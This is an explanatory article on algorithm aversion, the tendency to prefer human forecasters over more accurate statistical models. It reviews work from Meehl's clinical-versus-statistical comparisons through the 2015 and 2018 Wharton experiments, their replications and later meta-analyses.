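# Algorithm aversion: abandoning better forecasters after seeing them err

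## Human judgment against formulas: the record since Meehl

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Here, an algorithm is any fixed, evidence-based procedure for forecasting, from a hand-scored checklist to a machine-learning model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They reported that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also watched a human forecaster do worse.

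In its broad sense, algorithm aversion means a general preference for human forecasters, regardless of how a person has seen either humans or algorithms perform. Several teams had documented that preference before 2015. Dietvorst and colleagues cite studies in which people gave human advice more weight than an algorithm's, and thought less of professionals who consulted an algorithm instead of a person. In its narrow sense, the term means becoming less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err. Either can occur without the other, since a person with no objection to formulas may drop one after its first bad forecast, and a person who never trusted formulas has no trust to lose.

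In either sense, the aversion is a mistake only if the algorithm is the better forecaster. Most of the evidence on that comes from psychologists' comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person combines the information in their head, whether or not a clinic is involved. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule or formula combines it. The distinction depends on how the information is combined, not on what kind it is. A formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient seems withdrawn, and a person can read a page of test scores impressionistically.

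### Meehl's review and the 136 studies

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the existing comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The oldest comparison extracted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied a large group of Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 facts about each one, such as age and the nature of the crime, were favourable. The count's predictions of success on parole were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also set cases aside as doubtful, whereas the count covered everybody.

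Theodore Sarbin's comparison gave the humans a bigger advantage. A clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen from two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had the same two numbers along with personality and interest inventories, further test scores and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated .45 with the men's grades and .70 with the women's, compared with .35 and .69 for the counsellors' (1 would be perfect prediction, 0 no relation).

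In another of Meehl's cases, fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students. Their average absolute error, the average distance between the forecast and actual grade, was larger than that of a two-variable equation. When counsellors saw the equation's forecast before making their own, they still tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. Seeing the equation's forecast did help the weak forecasters, who became as accurate as the good ones.

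Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reclassified the exception as a tie, because its statistics had overstated the clinicians' success. Meehl was still cautious in 1954, because almost all the studies predicted success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and little was known about how skilled the clinicians were.

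A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues largely answered the objection that the evidence came from too narrow a range of subjects. It pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with outcomes from medical diagnosis to business failure. In each study, clinicians and a formula made predictions about the same individuals. The formula never had information that the clinicians lacked, and in most studies the clinicians had more. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

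Many of the studies behind that average were near-ties. Before the full report appeared, Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 64 that showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 that favoured the clinician. They counted a difference as a win only if it was about as large as that between getting 50% and 60% of cases right, a cutoff they admit was somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, formulas won in just under half the studies. Dietvorst and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis and conclude that algorithms are more accurate in the vast majority of forecasting tasks, but this tally supports only the weaker claim that they are often more accurate and seldom less so.

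Grove and Meehl would count the ties in the formula's favor because formulas cost less to use. Meehl once estimated that deciding by case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a decent reason to use formulas, but it does not make them better forecasters. Grove and Meehl found no common feature in the eight studies that favored the clinicians, and attributed those results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Experience and years of training made little difference to how well clinicians did.

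### Why even a crude formula does well

Robyn Dawes, then a psychologist at the University of Oregon, showed that formulas need hardly any tuning to beat human judgment. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, began with the department's own graduate admissions. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated .19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. A regression formula, weighted to best fit past cases, reached .38 using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. When Dawes instead put the three measures on a common scale and added them up, the sum correlated .48 with the faculty ratings.

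The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, too few to rely on alone. But the same pattern appears in the other tasks that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had assembled. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome.

| Task | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
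| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

For the random column, Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only the signs so that every factor counted in the right direction. Those formulas matched or beat the average judge on every task. Equal weights did better still, and they also beat regression in three of the four tasks with a figure for both. Regression weights are unstable when there are few past cases, and Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per factor before its weights are worth using.

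The explanation is partly mathematical. Changing the weights changes the ranking of cases less than one would expect: if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80 with each other. Adding up also turns several weak signals into a stronger one. Suppose that M factors on a common scale each correlate r with the outcome, and that their average correlation with one another is c. Their sum then correlates with the outcome at

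Mr / √(M + M(M − 1)c).

Ten factors that each correlate a feeble .20 with the outcome, and .10 with one another, yield a sum that correlates .46.

Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining that information into a judgment. In a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not usefully predict how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had coded did when a regression formula combined them.

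Inconsistency accounts for some of this failure. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to tell psychosis from neurosis using personality-test profiles, then built a formula to imitate each psychologist's ratings. In 26 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. Each formula was based on the psychologist's own ratings but applied the same weights every time, while the psychologist's weights drifted from case to case with context and irrelevant detail. Practice does not seem to fix the problem. In an earlier study, Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, and they were still much less accurate than an equally weighted sum of four variables.

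Experts are still needed to choose the factors and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a modern theoretical justification of Meehl's finding, limited to problems with a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data and evaluation only on average. This does not cover tasks such as a doctor working out which question to ask a patient next.

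### Accepting error, and the broken leg

Maximizing average accuracy can require accepting certain error in some cases, which many people find hard to accept. Einhorn made this the subject of a 1986 article, *Accepting Error to Make Less Error*. Suppose an outcome occurs 70% of the time and nothing else is known about the individual cases. Always predicting that outcome is right 70% of the time but guarantees a mistake in every other case, so forecasters may be tempted to predict the rarer outcome sometimes. A forecaster who does so 30% of the time will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). In 100 cases, this forecaster correctly predicts 9 of the 30 exceptions but gets 21 of the 70 ordinary cases wrong.

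Following a formula makes sense when the forecaster has no other relevant information. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula gives a probability of .84 that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast, and should clearly overrule the formula.

Clinicians have often cited the broken leg to defend departing from a formula. Grove and Meehl reply by considering predictions with two possible outcomes. When clinician and formula agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. In each of those cases, exactly one of them is right. If clinicians were right in most disagreements, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they seldom are.

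The reply is sound, but it treats all disagreements alike. Clinicians sometimes disagree with the formula because they have spotted a special fact, and sometimes because they have weighted the ordinary facts badly or unevenly. Careless overrides could outnumber good ones, in which case telling clinicians never to overrule the formula would prevent the good ones too and could make their predictions worse than if they overruled it selectively. Grove and Meehl concede this, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had addressed the question.

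They advise setting a high threshold for overriding the formula. The broken leg qualifies because anyone can verify the cast and everyone knows what a hip cast does to a person's mobility. A parole board's sense that a prisoner has reformed meets neither condition. Dawes adds that exceptions can be unfair, because a committee that admits a low-scoring applicant for some special talent rejects a higher-scoring one, whose talents it may never have looked into.

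### Explanations for the resistance

Most practitioners went on relying on their own judgment, and advocates of formulas offered several explanations. Meehl's 1986 list included ignorance of the research, fear of unemployment, professional self-image, loyalty to theories, a feeling that equations dehumanise people, and resentment of computers that outdo human minds. Grove and Meehl thought poor scientific education was probably the largest single factor. Dawes pointed to selective memory, since people readily recall cases the formula got wrong, and to self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a waiter who expects a poor tip from a table may serve it less attentively and get a poor tip as a result.

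Dawes also suspected that people want the future to be more predictable than it is. A dean dismissed the Oregon admissions formula because its correlation with later ratings was only .4, against .2 for the committee, remarking that "twice nothing is nothing". The formula explained 16% of the variance in those ratings, and the committee explained 4%. The dean's complaint makes sense only if some other method could predict much of the remaining 84%, and nobody had produced one. Similarly, the Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis. Dawes reports that the hospital gave it up because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better.

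These accounts are mostly anecdotes and conjectures from people who had spent decades failing to persuade their colleagues. Dietvorst and colleagues describe the literature before 2015 in much the same way. They name one exception, a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen, in which people with more expertise in the subject relied less on the algorithm and performed worse as a result.

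The conjectures make different predictions. People who fear for their jobs or dislike reducing people to numbers should resist a formula before it has made any forecasts. A demand for perfection should matter most after people have seen the formula fail. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to control whether people see the algorithm's errors before they choose.

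## The experiments of 2015 and 2018

In four of the five studies in their 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to see a statistical model's past forecasts, a human's, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their pay. The model was more accurate than the human in every study.

### What people saw and what they chose

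In Study 1, 361 people at the Wharton School's behavioural laboratory acted as MBA admissions officers. They read the application details of real former students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. They then forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates on a mix of grades, classmates' respect, first employer and later career. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model from the same kinds of information about hundreds of past students.

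One group then watched the model forecast 15 students' percentiles and learned the true percentile after each forecast. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and got the same feedback. A third group made their own forecasts and then saw both the model's forecasts and the true percentiles. The fourth group skipped this stage. All four groups then learned that they would make ten forecasts for money, and had to choose either their own forecasts or the model's to count for all ten.

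Study 3b repeated the design with 1,036 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They forecast US states' ranks, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as a state's population rank and its number of major airports. There were 10 practice forecasts, and the choice applied to a single paid forecast.

The 2015 paper shows people's choices only in a chart, but the raw data are public. *An example data analysis* recalculates the results for Study 1, and *Reproducing the original findings* does the same for Study 3b. Both are online teaching pages, and their figures match the published ones. The table gives the share of each group that chose the model.

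| What people saw before choosing | Study 1 (MBA students) | Study 3b (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 65% | 54% |
| Only their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model perform reduced the share of people who chose it by about 40 percentage points in Study 1 and by about 14 in Study 3b. Seeing their own errors made no detectable difference to people's choices. Yet in the practice round of Study 3b, the model was off by an average of 4.4 ranks, while the people who saw both its performance and their own were off by 8.3.

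Most participants who had seen neither forecaster perform chose the model. That counts against the idea that people reject formulas on principle, although the participants were students and online workers with no job or professional pride at stake.

In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and they were reluctant to bet on the model under each of three pay rules. Study 3a was an earlier run of the airline task with 410 people, and seeing the model perform also made them less likely to choose it. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. Seeing the model perform had the same effect, so a wish to back one's own forecasts cannot fully explain the aversion.

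### Losing confidence in the model

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the results to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes "the same mistake". Their main evidence is confidence ratings on a five-point scale. In Study 3b, people who had seen neither forecaster perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.75, compared with 3.36 among people who had seen both. Their confidence in themselves barely differed, at 2.92 and 2.90. Confidence in the model fell in all four studies that had a comparison group. Confidence in the human fell significantly only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger.

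More concrete questions produced a less lopsided result. People in Study 3b who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. Among people who had seen both, those expectations were 16 and 9, roughly half as high but still far above the actual scores of 6 for the model and 2 for people. In Study 1, people who had seen neither forecaster expected 37% of their own forecasts to land within 5 percentiles of the truth, compared with 27% among people who had seen only their own practice forecasts. The group that had seen both expected 32%, which was not clearly different from either figure. So people did learn something from their own mistakes, at least in some groups. They had expected more of the model to begin with, so their estimate of its score could drop further.

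People in Study 3b who had seen the model perform still expected it, on average, to do better than they would, yet 57% of them chose their own forecasts. Some of them may have been in the minority who thought they were better forecasters than the model, but that does not explain the whole effect. Among people who expected the model to make a larger number of perfect forecasts than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. It seems that the model had to look clearly better before people would choose it over the human.

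People gave these ratings after making their choice, so those who had bet on their own forecasts had a reason to rate the model poorly. Dietvorst and colleagues ran a statistical analysis that links seeing the model forecast to lower confidence in it, and lower confidence to choosing it less often, but the analysis cannot establish that people lost confidence before they chose.

The phrase "the same mistake" also goes beyond the data, because the two forecasters never made equal mistakes. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore infer that if people lose more confidence in the model after small errors than in the human after large ones, they should also do so when the errors are equal. This is plausible, but it ignores what people believed beforehand. A person has years of experience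 of their own judgment, so ten more forecasts may not change their opinion of it much, whereas the participants knew nothing about the model's performance beyond its ten forecasts.

In every group that answered the question, people thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. This contradicts the rival explanation that people stick with a human because they think a human has a better chance of getting a forecast exactly right, even if the model is better on average.

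### Whether choosing the human was an error

The full title of the 2015 paper says that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms. The choice was an error in that it cost them money, but whether people in Study 1 had good enough evidence to know better depends on what they saw.

Study 1 paid $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Over ten forecasts, the model would have earned $1.78 on average and people $1.38, so 17.8% of the model's forecasts and 13.8% of people's were hits. At those rates, a practice round of 15 forecasts would contain about 2.7 hits for the model and 2.1 for the person, a gap too small for anyone to notice reliably. If hits were independent, the model would come out ahead in only about 52% of practice rounds and the person in 29%, with the rest tied.

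People in Study 1, however, learned the pay rule only after the practice round, so they were not counting hits during it. They could more easily have noticed the size of the errors, which averaged 23.1 percentiles for the model and 26.7 for the people who saw both. The sample sizes in the paper's tests imply that 61 of the 90 people in that group saw the model outperform them by this measure. The other 29 had seen their own forecasts do at least as well as the model's, so preferring their own would not have meant ignoring the evidence. But even the 61 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it.

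Study 3b is better evidence that choosing one's own forecasts over the model's was a mistake. Participants knew before they practised that they would earn $1 for a perfect forecast, minus 15 cents for each rank of error. The model made about half as much error as they did, and about nine in ten of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Participants would have earned 49 cents on average by choosing the model and 30 cents by choosing themselves.

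The effect was also much smaller in Study 3b than in Study 1. The two studies differed in their participants, task and pay, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people abandon a model more readily when its advantage is hard to see. *Replication report resources*, a companion page to the reanalysis of Study 3b, lists the choice of task, data and algorithm as the main things that could change the result.

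The groups that made the better choice did not necessarily reason better. People in Study 3b who had seen neither forecaster chose the model more often, but they also thought it would get 30 states exactly right. They may have chosen it partly because they overestimated its accuracy, a mistake that seeing a few of its forecasts would have corrected.

Dietvorst and colleagues disclose some weaker results. They repeated the main comparison using only people in the "both" group who had seen the model outperform the human. In Study 3a this gave p = .111, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about 11% of the time even if seeing the model had no effect. The same comparison met the usual 5% threshold in Studies 1, 3b and 4, and Study 3a was small, with only about 90 such people. They say they ran Study 3b because similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results, and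 they wanted to be sure that Study 3a was not a fluke. Study 3b had two and a half times as many people and found a clear effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that result. The weaker studies are a reason to expect the effect to vary in size.

### Letting people adjust the forecasts

The 2015 paper ended without a remedy, but its results suggested a possible one. When participants in four of the studies compared the model's skills with the human's, they thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, and the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Perhaps people would accept a model if they could step in when it seemed to be going wrong.

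Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this idea in three main studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), which *Management Science* printed in 2018. Participants had to forecast high school seniors' percentiles on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. Before choosing a method, everyone learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

Study 1 had 288 laboratory participants. One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own, and 32% chose the model. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they used it, and 76% chose the model. A third group could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose it. The second and third groups made smaller errors and earned more than the first because more of their members used the model.

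People did not use all the freedom they had. Those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, an earlier draft that Wharton's website lists as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), also reports that among people who chose the model and could overrule 10 forecasts, only 39% overruled all 10.

A fourth group in Study 1 had no choice to make. They saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for the first group, who all made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. Showing people the model's forecast before they formed an opinion seems to have drawn them towards it. It also prevented the worst results, as nobody in this group had an average error above 28 percentiles.

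To test how much control people need, Study 2 varied how far its 816 online participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. The differences among those three figures were well within what chance would produce. Here too, people adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed, by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles.

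The result for the 2-percentile limit fits poorly with the paper's explanation of why adjustment helps. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people reject models because they cannot tolerate inevitable error, and will accept a model if they have a chance to reduce its errors. Their earlier draft had put more weight on a dislike of rigidity. But under a 2-percentile limit, even someone who moved every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut an average error of 17.5 only to 15.5. They conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care much less about how much they have. The wording of the options may also have made the adjustable model more appealing, since choosing to use "only" the model sounds more drastic than choosing to use it with adjustments "if need be". The studies did not test limits below 2 percentiles, so nobody knows whether a purely symbolic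 adjustment would work as well.

In both studies, the researchers told participants how large the model's errors were, but participants did not watch it make them. The studies therefore show that people are more willing to use a model they know to be imperfect if they can adjust it, but not whether adjustment overcomes algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, which is reluctance to use a model after seeing it err.

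Study 3 came closer to that situation. Its 818 online participants made two rounds of 10 forecasts. In the first round, half of them had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. All participants then learned their average error and their pay, and chose a method for the second round. Everyone could choose to use only the model's forecasts or only their own. Some people could also choose to adjust the model's forecasts by a limited amount, while the others could choose to adjust them freely.

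More than 80% of each group kept using the model in some form, and most people chose to combine it with their own judgment. People who could adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied with the process than those who could not, and were more likely to choose the model alone for the second round (30% against 12%). Dietvorst and colleagues are cautious about the last result because the people who had to accept the model's forecasts had made none of their own, so they had no feedback to show them how hard the task was.

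Study 3 did not measure how many people would have abandoned the model without an adjustable option, because everyone had one in the second round. Participants also saw a single average error for the whole first round, whereas participants in the 2015 experiments saw the errors one at a time.

The average errors in the second round, in percentiles, were as follows.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average absolute error |
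|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

These people had picked their own methods, so the table partly reflects differences between the people who chose each one. Those who trusted the model enough to use it alone may have differed in other ways from those who ignored it. One comparison avoids this problem because it uses random assignment. People who had to accept the model's forecasts in the first round were randomly assigned to be offered either limited or free adjustment in the second. Those offered the limited option made smaller errors than those offered the free option, whatever they went on to choose.

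The adjustments added little or nothing. The gap between 17.9 and 18.2 could be due to chance, and in the first round, when people had no choice of method, free adjustment did significantly worse than the model alone. The benefit came from getting people to use the model, and the limit kept them from making its forecasts much worse. This result depends on people knowing nothing that the model does not. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that when forecasters have important extra information, large adjustments can improve accuracy and a tight limit could do harm. They also wanted to see the studies repeated with professional forecasters.

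A supplementary experiment, Study S5, tested whether letting people adjust forecasts makes them more willing to use only an algorithm's forecasts or also another person's. Some of its 2,014 participants chose between their own forecasts and the model's, while others chose between their own and those of an earlier, non-expert participant. When participants could not change the alternative forecasts, 46% chose the model's and 21% chose the other person's. Letting them adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised these shares to 69% and 41%. The similar increases suggest that people dislike handing over a decision completely, whether to an algorithm or a person.

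Study S5 also bears on the claim about "the same mistake", because the researchers told everyone that the alternative, whether a model or a person, was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. People were more than twice as likely to accept the model's fixed forecasts as the person's. They had only read about the errors, and the study did not measure how much confidence they had lost. But the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people forgive a human for errors they would not accept from an algorithm.

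## Replications, contrary findings and explanations

The 2015 finding and the 2018 remedy are separate claims, and later experiments have reproduced both. Other experiments have found that people follow algorithms quite readily. Differences in what the participants knew and what they had to decide explain this apparent contradiction.

### Watching the algorithm err

In 2021, management accounting researchers repeated Study 3b, the airline-passenger task, with the same algorithm, pay rule and online marketplace. Among people who had seen neither forecaster perform, 67% chose the algorithm. Another group first made ten practice forecasts and learned after each one how far off they and the algorithm had been. In that group, 47% chose the algorithm. The shares in the original study were 54% and 42%. The researchers concluded that algorithm aversion had grown since 2014, but with roughly 220 people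 in each group, the difference between a 20-point drop and a 12-point drop could easily be due to chance.

The replication had no group that watched only the algorithm, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing the algorithm's errors from that of seeing one's own. The researchers also excluded 1,192 of the 3,032 participants, most of them because they never made the key choice. The practice rounds gave one group more time to drop out than the other, so the people who remained in the two groups may not have been fully comparable.

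The same experiment tested three ways of reducing the aversion. A 12-second limit on each forecast raised the share choosing the algorithm from 47% to about 56%, a borderline result. People under this limit were less confident in their own forecasts and about as confident in the algorithm, so the deadline seems to have worked by making them doubt themselves. Paying $2 regardless of accuracy made no clear difference. Nor did letting people pick which four of the five facts about each state the algorithm would use, although they may have thought that dropping a fact would make the algorithm less accurate.

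*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared people's use of human and automated advice. It did not find a general preference for human advice, but after receiving bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. This study came closer than anything in the 2015 paper to testing whether people punish an algorithm more than a person for failing.

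Not every experiment has found algorithm aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier work in which people solving logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an expert system, a type of computer program, than from a human. In a 1999 study by Dijkstra, people kept that preference after seeing the program make mistakes.

### Adjustable forecasts

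Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested the 2018 remedy on a new task in a preregistered study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their 280 participants forecast hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Hourly rentals ranged from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190, and participants learned that the model was off by 80 rentals on average.

One group had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 rounds, and 51% chose the model. In a second group, where people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes, 74% chose the model. The 23-point gain is almost the same as in the 2018 paper's Study 2. As in that study, participants had only read about the model's errors.

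A third group had no choice to make; they saw every forecast and could change it as they liked. Their average absolute error was 100 bikes, compared with 110 for the second group and 128 for the first. The model's was 80, so on average people would have done better to use its forecasts unchanged. Still, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that these people spotted and corrected its shortcomings. Some may have, but over only 20 forecasts others will have beaten it by luck.

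The experiment also tested whether people accept a model more readily if they can see how it works. About half the participants saw charts showing how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the forecast. Among participants who were then given a choice, 64% of those who had seen the charts chose the model, compared with 60% of those who had not. The difference was not significant, but only 180 people had a choice, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from an 11-point fall to an 18-point rise. The charts are therefore unlikely to help as much as adjustability did, though they could still help a little. Participants also saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, so they may not have studied them closely.

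### When people follow an algorithm's advice

In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again, rather than choosing a forecaster. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of people in an earlier study and only a pound off the man's actual weight. The researchers accurately described it to some participants as other people's average estimate, and to others as an algorithm's calculation from people's estimates.

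Their measure was weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first guesses 143 pounds and the advice is 163, a final guess of 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. A final guess of 149 gives a weight of 0.30. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1.

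In a study by Logg and colleagues, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as algorithmic and 0.30 when it was labelled as human. The researchers called this pattern algorithm appreciation and found it in other tasks too.

| Task | Advice labelled human | Same advice labelled algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 0.21 | 0.37 |
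| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing a man's weight, with one person as the human adviser | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Before seeing the data on romantic attraction, 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, predicted how people would respond. On average, they expected people to favor the human label by 0.14, but people favored the algorithmic label by about 0.11.

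The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was people's own judgment. Using the materials of the 2015 paper's Study 3a, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment.

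Experts were less receptive to algorithmic advice than lay people. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants to make the same four estimates, including the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they resisted advice in general. When the advice was labelled as algorithmic, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. That comparison rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them, giving a 12% chance to an event that then happened.

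Logg and colleagues' findings are compatible with the 2015 results. Nobody in their experiments had seen the algorithm err, and in the 2015 experiments most people who hadn't seen the model err also chose it.

The two kinds of experiment also measure different things, since one lets people blend their own estimate with the advice and the other makes them choose between the two. A person who gives advice a weight of 0.45 relies slightly more on their own initial estimate, and might well pick it if they had to choose. The same attitude could then count as appreciation when people can blend the estimates and as aversion when they must choose.

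People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms too little. In a follow-up with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the human advice an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice 0.34. For accuracy, they should have given the individual's advice a weight of about 0.5, because averaging two equally good guesses tends to cancel some of their errors, and the algorithm's advice a weight close to 1. They therefore underused the algorithm's advice by a wider margin, even though they preferred it.

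### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Researchers have used meta-analyses to test whether people generally prefer humans to AI. They report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, with negative values here meaning a preference for humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 comparisons involving 76,142 people and found an average of −0.21, a small preference for humans.

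Results vary widely around the average. The team's online results tables, *Descriptive Statistics*, give a prediction interval from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new study could plausibly find a strong preference for humans or a fairly strong one for AI. Much depends on the human alternative, as the average was −0.27 against human experts but 0.01, or no preference, against non-experts. People were also more averse to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than with limited autonomy (−0.05), which fits the finding that people like to keep some control.

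The aversion seems to be fading. It averaged −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. The newest studies in the analysis are from 2023, so few can have tested the chatbots people use now. Zehnle and colleagues also report weaker aversion in more realistic studies, but the separate comparisons in their tables give this only modest support. Studies with real incentives averaged −0.16 and the rest −0.22. Field studies averaged −0.25 and the rest −0.21. Neither difference was significant.

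*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and favour humans otherwise. Across 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people, the average effect was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 when they did not. Forecasting airline traffic seems to meet both conditions, which may be why people tend to choose the algorithm before they have seen it err.

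This contrast is much sharper than any single average, but it depends on who judged the conditions. According to MIT Sloan's account, coders rather than the original participants rated how capable AI would seem in each study and how much the task needed a personal touch. The coders may have judged ordinary opinion well, but the result is weaker evidence about how people think than it would be if the participants had given the ratings.

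The two reviews also differ on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards them (−0.83), though from only 13 comparisons, while the *Psychological Bulletin* review found appreciation more pronounced for physical robots than for intangible algorithms. Findings on capability are more consistent. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and also found that an AI's capability significantly influences whether people accept it.

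All this evidence is mainly about aversion in the broad sense. Zehnle and colleagues' tables do not separate people who had seen the AI make mistakes from people who had not, so an average near zero in recent studies would not show that the 2015 effect has disappeared.

### Gambling on a perfect forecast

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so that going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by 2 feels worse than going from a forecast that is off by 10 to one that is off by 12. This explanation does not require people to dislike algorithms.

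Someone whose displeasure rises less and less as errors get larger may reasonably prefer an erratic forecaster. Suppose that displeasure grows with the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2 each time. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but causes an average displeasure of only 1.58, so this person would prefer the human.

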